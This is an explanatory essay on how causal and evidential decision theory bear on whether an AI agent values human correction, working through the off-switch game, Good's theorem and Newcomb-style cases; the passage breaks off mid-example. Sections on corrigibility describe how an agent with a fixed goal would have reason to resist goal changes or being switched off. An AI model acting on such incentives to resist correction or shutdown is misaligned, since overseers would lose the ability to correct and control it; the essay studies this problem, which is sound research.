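# Does an Agent's Decision Theory Change How Much It Values Being Corrected?

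## Correction as evidence, and the decision theories to compare

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. Researchers in AI safety use it to ask whether a machine would have a reason to let people correct it. In one example, a personal assistant named Rob has a user, Alice, who needs somewhere to stay. Rob can book an expensive hotel at once, or propose it to Alice and wait for her answer. The computer scientist Stuart Russell devised the example to show that an assistant unsure of its user's wishes does better to ask. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth reworks the example to show how much one must assume to reach that conclusion.

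Asking takes time, and Alice may refuse. We can therefore measure how much Rob values correction by how much Rob would give up to hear Alice's opinion, or to let her stop the booking. The question is whether that amount would change if Rob kept the same beliefs and goal but followed a different rule for turning them into choices.

### Three things called correction

Alice can tell Rob that she dislikes the hotel and leave the decision to it. She can forbid the booking, which prevents it whatever Rob thinks of her reasons. Or she can edit Rob's software to give it a different goal. Writers on AI safety use "correction" and related terms for all of these, often together. Nayebi (2026), for instance, describes a safe system as one that stays "amenable to correction, shutdown, or modification".

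Alice's answer is advisory if Rob hears it before making its own choice, and binding if it takes effect whatever Rob then thinks. A deferring agent proposes an action and lets the human's answer settle whether it happens, so it accepts a binding answer. Such an answer usually informs Rob as well, since a refusal suggests that Alice dislikes the hotel. But as Neth points out, it also removes an option, because Rob cannot learn that Alice refuses and then book anyway. This matters because the case for asking rests on a theorem about free evidence, which the agent can get without losing anything or changing its options or goals. A binding answer does not quite fit that description, although advice can. The difference has no effect as long as Alice knows what she wants and answers truthfully, because Rob would then follow her advice anyway.

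The argument from uncertainty, which concerns telling and stopping, comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which models a robot that may act, switch itself off or let a human decide. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) restates the design behind it as three principles: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. Such a robot can learn from a refusal. If Alice turns down only the hotels she would dislike, her refusal is evidence that booking would have been a mistake by Rob's own standard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the reasoning "exactly analogous to the theorem of non-negative expected value of information", known as Good's theorem, under which free evidence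 never has negative expected value.

The argument needs a link between the answer and Alice's wishes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast a person who switches the robot off with a lightning strike that does the same. The lightning gives no information about whether the robot's plan was good, so the robot has no reason to leave itself open to being switched off that way.

Changing Rob's goal is a different matter. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers an agent that maximises a fixed measure of success and then learns that its programmers meant to give it a different one. The agent has learned something about its programmers, but nothing about which actions score well on its current measure, which is the only one it uses to judge the proposed change. By that measure the change usually looks like a loss, because a future version of the agent would be working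 towards something else. So the agent has a reason to prevent it.

Making the agent uncertain does not remove this difficulty, because an uncertain agent still has some fixed way of working out what its goal should be. Soares and colleagues imagine a machine built to maximise people's internal satisfaction, whose programmers expect that they can simply complain if it misbehaves. The machine would have reason to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but Soares and colleagues would still expect it to resist if someone tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people. More recent work tries to build in the acceptance of new goals directly. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes a way to rewrite a goal so that the agent pursues the reward it predicts it would get if it could block updates without penalty, which is meant to leave it nothing to gain from actually blocking them.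 That work is separate from the argument about evidence, and from here on "correction" means only a human's approval or rejection of what an agent proposes.

### Credence, utility and two formulas

An act is something the agent can do at will, such as booking the hotel or doing nothing. A state is a way the world might be that affects how the act turns out, such as Alice liking or disliking the hotel. A credence is the agent's degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a probability. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's goal, which for Rob means how good it is for Alice.

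In Russell's version, Rob thinks that the hotel's utility is equally likely to lie anywhere between −40 and 60, and doing nothing has utility 0. Rob therefore has credence 0.6 that Alice would like the hotel, with an average utility of 30 if she would, and credence 0.4 that she would not, with an average of −20. Booking at once has an expected utility of 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × (−20) = 10. If a random process, like the lightning, approved 60 per cent of Rob's proposals, waiting for approval would be worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6, and Rob would do better to book at once.

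Nothing so far separates one decision theory from another. For that, the states have to be correlated with what the agent does. Let K stand for a description of the factors that the agent's act cannot influence, c(K) for the agent's credence in that description, and V(A and K) for the value of doing act A when K is true. Causal decision theory ranks acts by their causal value, adding up over all the possible Ks:

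U(A) = Σ c(K) × V(A and K)

Evidential decision theory ranks them by their evidential value:

V(A) = Σ c(K given A) × V(A and K)

The term c(K given A) is the agent's credence in K supposing it does A, which is c(A and K) divided by c(A). *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1990) sets the two formulas side by side in this form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Allan Gibbard and William Harper had already used the letters V and U in 1978, with V for how welcome an act would be as news and U for how effectively it would attain the agent's goals.

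Both theories take account of what an act brings about. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) divides each state into a part that the act influences and a part that it does not. Both theories handle the influenced part in the same way, through V(A and K), which is an average over the results that A might have if K is true. They differ only in the weights they give to the Ks.

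The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates why the restriction on K matters with a student's bad argument. The student reasons that whether she passes her exam or fails it, she would have had more fun without studying, so she should not study. But studying affects whether she passes, so "pass" and "fail" cannot serve as Ks. Suppose she has credence 0.9 in passing if she studies and 0.2 if she does not. Passing is worth 1 with study and 5 without; failing is worth −8 with study and −2 without. Studying then has an expected value of 0.1, and not studying has an expected value of −0.6. If studying causes the whole difference in her chances, causal and evidential agents agree that she should study.

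### Newcomb's problem

The standard case in which the theories recommend different choices is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. Earlier, a predictor forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. The example assumes that the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever way the agent chooses, and that utility is proportional to money.

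| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The agent's choice cannot influence what is already in the box, so the two columns are the Ks. An evidential agent weights them by its credences conditional on each act. If it takes one box, its credence that the million is there is 0.99, and the evidential value is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. If it takes both, that credence is 0.01, and the value is 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000, so an evidential agent takes one box.

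A causal agent uses the same credence, p, that the million is there when evaluating either act. Taking one box has a causal value of 1,000,000p, and taking both has a causal value of 1,000,000p + 1,000. The agent may not know p, which depends on how likely it thinks it is to take one box, but it doesn't need to, because taking both is worth $1,000 more for every p.

If a fair coin toss decides what is in the box instead of the predictor, the agent's choice is no longer evidence about the contents, so c(K given A) equals c(K) and the two formulas are equivalent. Both give 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for two. In general, causal and evidential agents assign every act the same value whenever the Ks are probabilistically independent of the acts. Rob's hotel is such a case as long as his booking is not evidence of Alice's tastes. When the stakes are as lopsided as Newcomb's, however, a slight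 correlation is enough for the theories to recommend different acts. With these payoffs, an evidential agent switches to one box as soon as the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05 per cent.

Predictors of this kind are fanciful, but there are more ordinary cases of what decision theorists call a symptomatic act, one that is evidence for something it does not influence. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* also works through an old tobacco-industry story in which a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth 1 more than abstaining whether or not the smoker gets cancer, and cancer lowers the value of either outcome by 10. If credence in cancer is 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given abstaining, the evidential value of smoking is −7 and that of abstaining is −2, so an evidential agent abstains. Defenders of the evidential theory reply that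 the case is badly described, because a person who feels the desire already has the evidence about the gene, and acting on the desire adds none. That seems right for people who know their own desires and take them into account when choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the objection that some agents lack such self-knowledge, and that a decision theory should cover them too.

Philosophers have not settled which choice is right in Newcomb's problem. David Lewis said that the evidential theory commends "an irrational policy of managing the news". Its defenders answer that agents who take one box nearly always leave with a million. Isaacs and Levinstein think the evidential theory is mistaken on other grounds, but they concede that Newcomb's problem does not show this, partly because rival theories also recommend taking one box, for reasons unrelated to news. To work out how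 much each kind of agent values correction, we only need to know what it would do.

### What "Jeffrey-style" can mean

A phrase like "a Jeffrey-style agent" could refer to any of three ideas named after Richard Jeffrey, who first developed evidential decision theory in full.

It may mean an agent that follows the evidential formula, as in Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Skyrms explains that Jeffrey wanted to handle cases in which states depend on acts, like the student's exam, without using causal concepts. Jeffrey did this by treating acts as propositions to which the agent itself assigns credences.

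It may instead mean an agent that applies the test Jeffrey added in the second edition, after Newcomb's problem had convinced him that the most welcome act is not always the one to choose. An act passes this test, called ratifiability, if it is still the best one supposing the agent has chosen it. According to Skyrms, Jeffrey never defined ratifiability precisely, and a precise definition has to bring back the distinction between acts and the states they cannot influence. An agent that uses the test therefore relies on causal judgements, even though the test comes from Jeffrey.

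Or the phrase may refer to Jeffrey conditioning, which is a rule for learning and has no direct bearing on how to choose. The usual rule, conditionalization, replaces each credence with the credence conditional on what the agent has learned. *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* explains that conditionalization suits experiences that make some proposition certain, and that Jeffrey's rule extends it to experiences that only make a proposition more or less probable. If Rob heard Alice over a bad line and came away 90 per cent sure that she had said yes, it could use Jeffrey's rule to adjust its other credences. Causal and evidential agents can both use the rule.

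### The order of work

General statements about which decision theories value evidence are hard to rely on because they appear to conflict. Neth notes that Good's theorem does not apply under either causal or evidential decision theory if states and acts are correlated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 2024 paper by Nielsen shows that only causal decision theory respects the value of information. The two results presumably make different assumptions about which acts are correlated with states, and finding out what follows for a particular agent requires doing the calculation for that agent.

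The standard case comes first, with an agent that maximises expected utility, is certain to conditionalize, and has acts that are no evidence about the states. We can then drop these assumptions one at a time. The agent's later choice, or its decision to look, may be evidence about the world. It may learn by some other rule, or give extra weight to the worst outcomes. It may also be able to fix its later choice in advance, which changes how the evidence can affect it. Deference comes after these cases because Alice's answer, unlike free evidence, is binding, so Rob has to follow it even if she is wrong.

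## Calculate what free evidence is worth in the standard case

The value of free evidence is the expected value of choosing after learning it, minus the expected value of choosing now. The expected value of choosing now is that of the act that is best by the agent's present credences. To find the expected value of choosing after learning the evidence, we take each result it might have, work out what the agent's credences would be after learning that result, and calculate the expected value of the act that would then be best. We then multiply each value by the probability of its result and add up the products.

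Ian Wells gives a simple case in *Evidence and Rationalization*. One of two opaque boxes, A and B, contains $100 and the other is empty. The agent is 75 per cent confident that the money is in A. It may take one box straight away, or look inside A and then take one. If utility is again proportional to money, taking A straight away is worth 0.75 × 100 = 75 and taking B is worth 25. An agent that looks first will take A if it sees the money and B if it doesn't, and get 100 either way. The look is therefore worth 100 − 75 = 25, so the agent should be willing to pay up to $25 for it.

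Most evidence is less decisive than looking. Suppose the agent cannot look, but can ask a witness who names the right box 80 per cent of the time, whichever box holds the money. The witness names A with probability 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65, in which case the agent's credence in A rises to 0.6/0.65, or about 0.92. The witness names B with probability 0.35, in which case the agent's credence in B rises to 0.2/0.35, or about 0.57, which is just enough to make it switch. Asking first is worth 0.65 × 92.3 + 0.35 × 57.1 = 80, which is 5 more than choosing without asking.

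### The proof

We can see why the value never falls below zero by splitting each act's expected value into one part for each thing the witness might say. For example, the agent's credence that the money is in A and the witness names B is 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15, so that possibility contributes 15 to the expected value of taking A.

| | Witness names A | Witness names B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | 60 | 15 | 75 |
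| Take B | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Take whichever is better in each column | 60 | 20 | 80 |

An agent that asks first can pick the better entry in each column instead of committing now to a whole row, and the total of those entries is at least as large as the total of any single row.

The general proof has the same structure. Let E stand for a possible result of the evidence, and keep K for a state and V(A and K) for the value of doing act A in that state. Define the contribution of result E to the value of act A as

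g(A, E) = Σ c(K and E) × V(A and K)

adding up over all the Ks. These contributions are the entries in the table.

Exactly one result will be true, so each c(K) is the sum of c(K and E) over all the results. The value of doing A now is therefore the sum of g(A, E) over the results, and the value of choosing now is the largest such sum for any act.

If the agent learns E first, its credence in K becomes c(K given E), and it picks the act with the highest expected value by those new credences. We multiply that value by c(E) to get E's contribution to the value of learning first. Since c(E) × c(K given E) = c(K and E), this contribution is the largest g(A, E) of any act A. The value of learning first is the sum of these maxima over every possible result E.

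Let A* be the act that is best at present. For every result E, the largest g(A, E) is at least as big as g(A*, E), because A* is one of the available acts. Summing over the results gives Good's theorem, which says that the sum of the maxima is at least the maximum of the sums, which is the value of A*.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare the agent to a government choosing among tax regimes to maximise total income. If it can choose the best regime for each American state, the national total will be at least as high as under any single nationwide regime.

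### When the evidence is worth nothing

The two sums are equal if the same act is best after every result that the agent thinks possible. The evidence then gives the agent no reason to change its choice, so the value of the evidence is zero. If no single act is best after every such result, the value is positive.

A witness who is right 70 per cent of the time is worth nothing to the agent with the two boxes. If that witness names B, the agent's credence in A falls from 0.75 to about 0.56, but it still takes A. Above 75 per cent reliability, the agent follows the witness, and the witness's value is 100 times the reliability, minus 75. A witness who is wrong 80 per cent of the time is worth 5, the same as one who is right 80 per cent of the time, because the agent can take the box the witness did not name.

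Confidence also reduces the value of evidence. If the agent were 95 per cent sure of box A, a look inside would be worth only 5, and the 80 per cent witness would be worth nothing. But more confidence never makes the value negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues rely on this when they say that, if the human chooses rationally, a robot has no incentive to disable its off switch, even if it is highly confident that its plan is good.

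### A free tip can still mislead

The theorem concerns what the agent should expect before it learns anything. Ahmed and Salow point out that a tip may be wrong, and that listening is better only according to the agent's prior credences. The 80 per cent witness has a 20 per cent chance of saving the agent from the wrong box and a 15 per cent chance of talking it out of the right one. The witness's value of 5 comes from this difference.

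Whether the agent actually gains on average depends on how accurate its credences are. If it faced the boxes 100 times and the frequencies matched its credences, it would win 75 times without the witness and 80 times with the witness. If the witness were in fact right only half the time, the agent would win about 50 times after asking, and would have done much better by ignoring the offer. The proof still holds, because it uses only the agent's own credences.

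Accurate evidence may also fail to help. Gyenis, Rédei and Wroński (2026), in *Uncountably many conditionally inaccessible decisions exist in every finite probability space*, consider an agent whose credences differ from the objective probabilities and who learns only part of the truth about those probabilities. They prove that, whatever credences the agent starts with over three or more possibilities, there are choices that no such partial truth would enable it to get right. They also prove that the agent's original credences already favoured the wrong act in each of these cases, so the evidence does not turn a good choice into a bad one.

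### Where the theorem came from

The statistician I. J. Good published his proof in a three-page note in 1967. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), he was answering a question from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A horse may have one probability of winning given only its jockey's name and another given everything we know about the race. If both probabilities are correct relative to their evidence, why should we use the second when we bet? Good answered that we can expect to do at least as well by using more evidence, if that evidence is free.

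Others had found the result before him. Frank Ramsey sketched it in the 1920s in two manuscript pages. They stayed unpublished for decades, and Brian Skyrms came across them in an archive in 1986. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a version for repeated bets in 1931, and L. J. Savage proved the theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, argues that defining what gathering evidence is worth was the more important contribution, and credits Hosiasson with publishing the definition first.

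Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* reconstructs Ramsey's argument using a curve that plots the value of the best available act against the agent's credence that the money is in A. For the two boxes, the curve is a V that falls from 100 at credence 0 to 50 at credence 0.5, then climbs back to 100 at credence 1. The witness will move the agent's credence from 0.75 to either 0.92 or 0.43, but the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is still 0.75. Because the V bends upwards, the weighted average of the values at the new credences can't be lower than the value at the old one, and here it is higher (80 rather than 75). In Ramsey's own case, the agent could adjust its act by small degrees, so the curve was smooth and bent upwards everywhere, and any relevant evidence had positive value.

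### The assumptions, as a checklist

The proof is valid, so an agent that rightly refuses free evidence must break one of its assumptions. Before applying the theorem to an agent, we should check that:

- The states are independent of the acts, and of whether the agent looks. An evidential agent facing Newcomb's problem would turn down a free look inside the opaque box.
- The possible results form a partition, which means that exactly one of them is true and the agent learns which one. Ahmed and Salow give the example of a glance at an unmarked clock, where a hand at 52 minutes tells the agent only "51 to 53" and a hand at 53 tells it "52 to 54", so that the results overlap.
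- The agent is certain that it will conditionalize on what it learns and then choose the best act. Skyrms imagines a prisoner of the villain Khan, who is about to insert a mindworm that will make the prisoner conditionalize on the opposite of whatever an experiment shows.
- Learning leaves the agent's options and goals unchanged. In an Abbott and Costello film that Skyrms recalls, Costello has to keep a match dry, and reports that he is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago.
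- The agent maximises expected utility and has a precise credence in each state. An agent whose credence in box A is only "somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9" does not meet this condition, and Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the theorem does not carry over to such agents under the plausible existing theories of how they should choose.

The evidence must also be free, which Ahmed and Salow take to mean that getting it costs no money, takes no time and forgoes no opportunities. It may not be free if other people react to someone having it. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, cite a 1971 result by the economist Jack Hirshleifer that people can end up worse off because of how others respond when someone acquires information. London and Mohseni also require that, when there are infinitely many possibilities, the probabilities of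 separate possibilities add up in the normal way. An agent that thinks every whole number equally likely to win a lottery violates this condition, because each number would have probability zero and yet one of them is certain to win.

The condition about options and goals needs the most care when the evidence comes from a person. Costello's test gave him good information but used up the match. Similarly, a binding refusal from Alice removes the option of booking.

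Sometimes an option remains available, but learning makes it worse. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography and could find out who the villain is before choosing. Knowing would spoil the novel, so the reader sensibly prefers to choose without finding out. Reading a spoiled novel seems to be a different act from reading an unspoiled one. If so, learning has changed the options, and the theorem does not cover the case. Schwarz also uses the example to question whether real evidence ever forms a partition. Someone who reads the plot summary learns both who the villain is and that they now know it, and the second fact ruins the book. If every possible result includes that second fact, the results no longer cover the possibility that the reader never looks.

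London and Mohseni also prove that, under broad conditions, an agent unsure of its own values can expect to gain by working out what it values before it acts. The proof assumes that the agent's present valuation of an act equals the average of the valuations it expects to have after reflection. An agent that expects its programmers to replace its goal has no reason to meet that condition, so this theorem gives it no reason to welcome the replacement.

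Looking is an act, so its value should come from whichever decision theory the agent follows. Schwarz objects that the standard proof instead uses "a hand-wavy shortcut". Wells writes out a separate calculation for each theory. A causal agent that has learned E picks the act A with the highest Σ c(K given E) × V(A and K), and weights that value by c(E). An evidential agent also treats the act itself as evidence, so it uses c(K given E and A) in place of c(K given E). It then weights the value by c(E given looking), its credence in E supposing that it looks. In Wells's two-box case, neither looking nor taking a box is evidence about where the money is, so the two calculations agree and both agents value the look at 25.

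## Check whether later choices are themselves evidence: the evidential agent

In Newcomb's problem, causal and evidential agents no longer agree on how valuable it is to look inside the opaque box before choosing. Skyrms adds the condition that the predictor is just as accurate about people who are offered the chance to look.

If an evidential agent looks inside the opaque box, it will take both boxes whether it sees the million or nothing, because taking both is then worth $1,000 more than taking one. The agent can work this out before looking, and it treats taking both boxes as evidence that the opaque box is empty. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the agent therefore expects $11,000 from looking, the same as from taking both boxes without looking.

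An agent that doesn't look takes one box, which is worth $990,000. The free look is worth $11,000 − $990,000 = −$979,000, so the evidential agent would pay up to $979,000 not to see inside the box.

The evidential agent loses less by looking when the predictor is less accurate. With accuracy r, the value of the look is 1,000 − 1,000,000 × (2r − 1), or −799,000 at 90 per cent and −199,000 at 60 per cent. The value reaches zero at 50.05 per cent, and below that accuracy the agent takes both boxes anyway.

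A causal agent takes both boxes whether or not it looks inside the box first, so it would not pay to look or to avoid looking.

So Good's theorem fails for evidential agents. Skyrms credits this finding to a 1980 paper by Ernest Adams and Roger Rosenkrantz on betting and gathering information in Jeffrey's theory, and to his own 1982 paper. We can find where the theorem fails by splitting each act's value into one part for each thing the agent might see, as in its proof.

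| | Sees the million | Sees an empty box | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 | 0.01 × 0 = 0 | 990,000 |
| Take both boxes | 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 10,010 | 0.99 × 1,000 = 990 | 11,000 |

In the standard case, every entry in a column uses the same credences, so switching acts after seeing the evidence does not change the chance of having seen it. Here the credences differ from row to row. An agent that sees the million switches from one box to two to gain $1,000. But because it can foresee the switch, its credence that it will see the million falls from 0.99 to 0.01.

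### What the agent is paying to avoid

Isaacs and Levinstein call a version of this case Optional Newcomb. The experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1, and an evidential agent pays. Although Isaacs and Levinstein reject the evidential theory, they don't think the payment counts much against it. The agent is paying to stop itself from later making a choice it now thinks is bad.

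We can check that diagnosis by moving the announcement to after the agent's choice is final. The agent then takes one box and expects 990,000 whether or not the experimenters reveal the contents, so it would pay nothing to prevent the announcement. It would also pay nothing if it could commit to one box before the announcement. The agent would pay to avoid the announcement only because of what it would do after hearing it.

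There is still something odd about preferring one box now while knowing that one would prefer two after learning the contents, whatever they are. Schwarz's *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)* turns this oddity into an argument for taking both boxes. A friend who had seen inside the opaque box would advise taking both, whatever she saw. The agent already knows this, so it should take both even without her advice. The argument relies on the principle that anyone who would prefer A to B on every possible answer to some question should prefer A to B without the answer. Schwarz finds the argument persuasive, and evidential decision theory violates the principle.

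The philosopher Arif Ahmed, the evidential theory's leading defender, offers an example meant as a counterexample to the principle, and Schwarz adapts it. A soldier can buy armour for tomorrow's battle or spend the money on drink. The armour would greatly improve the soldier's chance of survival, so the soldier should buy it. But suppose a time-traveller first reveals whether the soldier will survive. Ahmed argues that the armour is then a waste of money either way, because it cannot save a soldier who is going to die, and a soldier who is going to live does not need it.

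Schwarz replies that a soldier who hears "you will die" and decides against armour should expect to die of a blow that armour might well have stopped, and so should think the decision a mistake. Schwarz suspects that only people who already favour taking one box will find Ahmed's reasoning intuitive, and I see no neutral reason to accept that reasoning.

A soldier who reasons as Ahmed suggests also does worse by listening to the news. Suppose survival is worth 100 and the drink 1, and the chance of survival is 0.9 in armour and 0.5 without. The soldier will buy the drink after either answer, so listening is worth 0.5 × 100 + 1 = 51, while buying armour without listening is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90. Even a causal agent would refuse to listen if it expected to react that way, because going without armour causes more soldiers to die. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, taking both boxes doesn't affect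 what is already inside them.

### Refusing to look when a fair coin decides the money

Evidential agents who pay a modest fee to avoid looking in the opaque box in Newcomb's problem still end up richer, on average, than causal agents. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, attributes this to the predictor, who puts the million in front of evidential agents far more often than causal ones. *Why ain'cha rich? (EDC, ch.7, part 1)* compares this to a dinner where the host offers causal theorists a fine menu and evidential theorists a choice of rotten meat or stale bread. The causal theorists would eat better, but nobody would take that as evidence for their theory.

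Wells therefore constructs a case in which a box holds a cheque for $6,000 if a fair coin landed heads and a bill for $4,000 if it landed tails. The agent must take the box, but can either pay $3,000 for it or take it for free. A predictor has forecast this choice and set a light. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and the predictor expected the agent to take it for free, and off if the box holds the bill and the predictor expected the agent to pay. In the other two cases, a second coin toss sets the light. The agent can see the light for free or pay $2,000 not to see it.

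Assume for simplicity that the predictor is never wrong. The evidential values are then:

| | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light not seen | −2,000 | 1,000 |
| Light on | 3,000 | 2,667 |
| Light off | −3,667 | −4,000 |

If the light is on and the agent pays for the box, the predictor must have expected it to pay, and the light can then be on only if the box holds the cheque. Paying therefore brings a certain 6,000 − 3,000 = 3,000, while taking the box for free leaves a one-in-three chance of the bill. If the light is off, taking the box for free makes the bill certain, while paying leaves a one-in-three chance of the cheque. So an evidential agent that looks at the light will pay for the box whether the light is on or off. Looking is worth −2,000 to it and not looking is worth 1,000, so the value of the free look is −3,000.

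The evidential agent pays the $2,000 fee, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A causal agent sees the light but ignores it, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average. Each has an even chance of a cheque.

Ahmed's reply, *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, denies that Wells has described a single decision problem in which evidential agents do worse. It identifies four problems that the example could represent, and argues that evidential agents do at least as well as causal agents in each. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, explains the objection. The two agents start with different beliefs about what will happen, because each expects to follow its own theory after seeing the light. Isaacs and Levinstein raise the same objection.

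The objection is correct that an agent's willingness to pay the fee depends on what it expects to do after seeing the light. A causal agent that expected to pay $3,000 after seeing the light would also pay $2,000 to avoid seeing it, and an evidential agent that expected to take the box for free would look. But the two agents' forecasts differ because their theories recommend different acts once the light is visible. Weatherson adds that the agents in the original Newcomb problem also have different beliefs, since one expects to find a million and the other expects an empty box. If that makes a comparison unfair, evidential theorists lose their favourite argument, that followers of their theory get rich. The value of a look to an agent that follows the evidential theory throughout has to be calculated from that agent's own forecast, and it is −3,000.

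An older example by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius is less useful for separating the theories. The Yankees win 90 per cent of their games against the Red Sox. Before each game, an agent must either risk $2 to win $1 on the Yankees or risk $1 to win $2 on the Red Sox, and a perfect predictor first announces whether the agent's bet will win. An evidential agent always bets on the Red Sox, because it would rather win $2 than $1 if it hears "win", and rather lose $1 than $2 if it hears "lose". It loses 70 cents a game on average. Without the announcement it would bet on the Yankees and gain 70 cents, so the announcement is worth −$1.40 a game.

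Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, object that the example is subtly incoherent, drawing on the philosopher Michael Dummett's discussion of when someone can coherently believe in backward causation. They also object that Arntzenius averages the returns over the wrong set of acts. Wells agrees that the example fails. Among people who hear "win", those who back the Red Sox do better, and the same is true among people who hear "lose". So the evidential agent does not bet badly once it has heard the announcement. If the example is coherent, the announcement is still worth −$1.40 beforehand.

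But Wells shows that a causal agent would pay to silence the predictor too. If the agent hears "lose" and expects to back the Yankees, it concludes that the Red Sox will win and wants to switch. If it then expects to back the Red Sox, it wants to switch back. Because it can't count on sticking with the Yankees, a small fee for silence is worth paying.

In a different case from Weatherson, an agent sees how a fair coin landed and then says "Up" or "Down". A demon that has predicted the agent's strategy hears the word and guesses how the coin landed. The evidential agent says "Up" on heads and "Down" on tails, which tells the demon how the coin landed, and its average payoff is 42. An agent that follows the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's version of causal decision theory says "Up" either way and averages 127. An agent that could not see the coin would also say "Up" and average 127, so seeing the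 coin is worth 42 − 127 = −85 to the evidential agent. The demon reacts to how the agent uses what it sees, so this isn't a clean failure of Good's theorem.

Weatherson concludes that we should stop judging these theories by how much their followers win. Most of the gap between the two agents' average winnings comes from one payoff of 400, which the agent gets only if the coin lands heads and the demon guesses wrong. If that payoff were below 60, the evidential agent would do better on average, even though the two theories differ only about what to do on tails. That seems a good reason to use these cases to calculate what evidence is worth to each agent, not to decide which agent is rational.

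### Choosing evidence for the choice it will produce

An evidential agent can also foresee that evidence will change its choice and not object. In *Evidence and Rationalization*, Wells asks whether we can ever make an act rational by doing something we know in advance will make it rational. Ordinary research doesn't count, because a student who wants to skip studying can look up whether studying helps but can't be sure of finding the answer she wants.

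In Wells's example, Sue may take box A or box B, one of which contains $100. There is also a red switch and a green switch, and she may look at one of them before she chooses. A predictor has forecast which box she will take. One fair coin then decided whether the money went into the box that the predictor expected her to take, and another helped to set the switches, as follows:

| Switches that are on | Chance | Money, if the predictor expected A | Money, if the predictor expected B |
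|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/4 | In A | In B |
| One (green if A was expected, red if B was) | 1/2 | Equally likely in A or B | Equally likely in A or B |
| Neither | 1/4 | In B | In A |

Assume again that the predictor is never wrong, and suppose Sue sees that the red switch is on. If she takes A, the predictor expected A, so both switches must be on and the money is in A, which makes A worth 100. If she takes B, there is a two-thirds chance that the money is there, so B is worth about 67. Now suppose the red switch is off. A gives her a one-third chance of the money, and B gives her none. An evidential Sue takes A in both cases. By the same reasoning with the colours reversed, she takes B if she looks at the green switch, whether it is on or off.

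Before Sue looks, each box is worth 50. Looking at either the red or the green switch is also worth ¼ × 100 + ¾ × 33.3 = 50. The evidence therefore has zero value, in line with Good's theorem, and under the evidential theory Sue may look at either switch or at neither. This means she can decide which box it will be rational to take by choosing which switch to look at.

Wells thinks a theory of rationality should not allow this, because its requirements would put no pressure on someone who can choose them. He imagines that Sue has a duplicate, Lu, who will share the winnings but cannot speak her language. Sue looks at the red switch and Lu at the green one, and they fight over which box to take. Both knew beforehand that they would fight and which side each would take. Lewis objected that the evidential theory recommends managing the news, and Wells adds that it also recommends a policy of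 "managing its own requirements".

A causal agent that is evenly unsure which box it will take stays indifferent between them after looking at either switch. If it is sure that it will take A, seeing the red switch on favours A and seeing it off favours B, so the agent can't tell in advance which box looking will favour. Wells also considers a causal agent that wrongly believes it will follow the evidential theory after looking. This agent expects looking to change what is rational, but it doesn't, so the contrast between the theories does not depend on giving the two agents different beliefs.

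Wells admits that he has no proof that such rationalization is impossible, and leaves readers to decide whether it is a flaw in the theory. The example would be more troubling if Sue did worse by rationalizing, but she has an even chance of $100 whichever switch she looks at. Wells adds a one-cent prize for looking, which makes it irrational for an evidential Sue to take a box straight away, but anyone would look at a switch to get a free cent. A more practical worry is that someone else could choose which switch she sees, and so steer her to either box while showing her only true information.

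### Paying to spoil a signal

In all these cases the evidence affects a later choice, but Isaacs and Levinstein's main example, Torture, has no such choice. John's captors have tossed a fair coin. They will free him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. He sits in a cell, where a light flashes once in each of two rounds. Each flash is red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and green with probability 0.9 if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later flash is red too. After each round, his captors erase his memory of it. John is certain that he makes the same decision every time he sees red, and he has just seen red.

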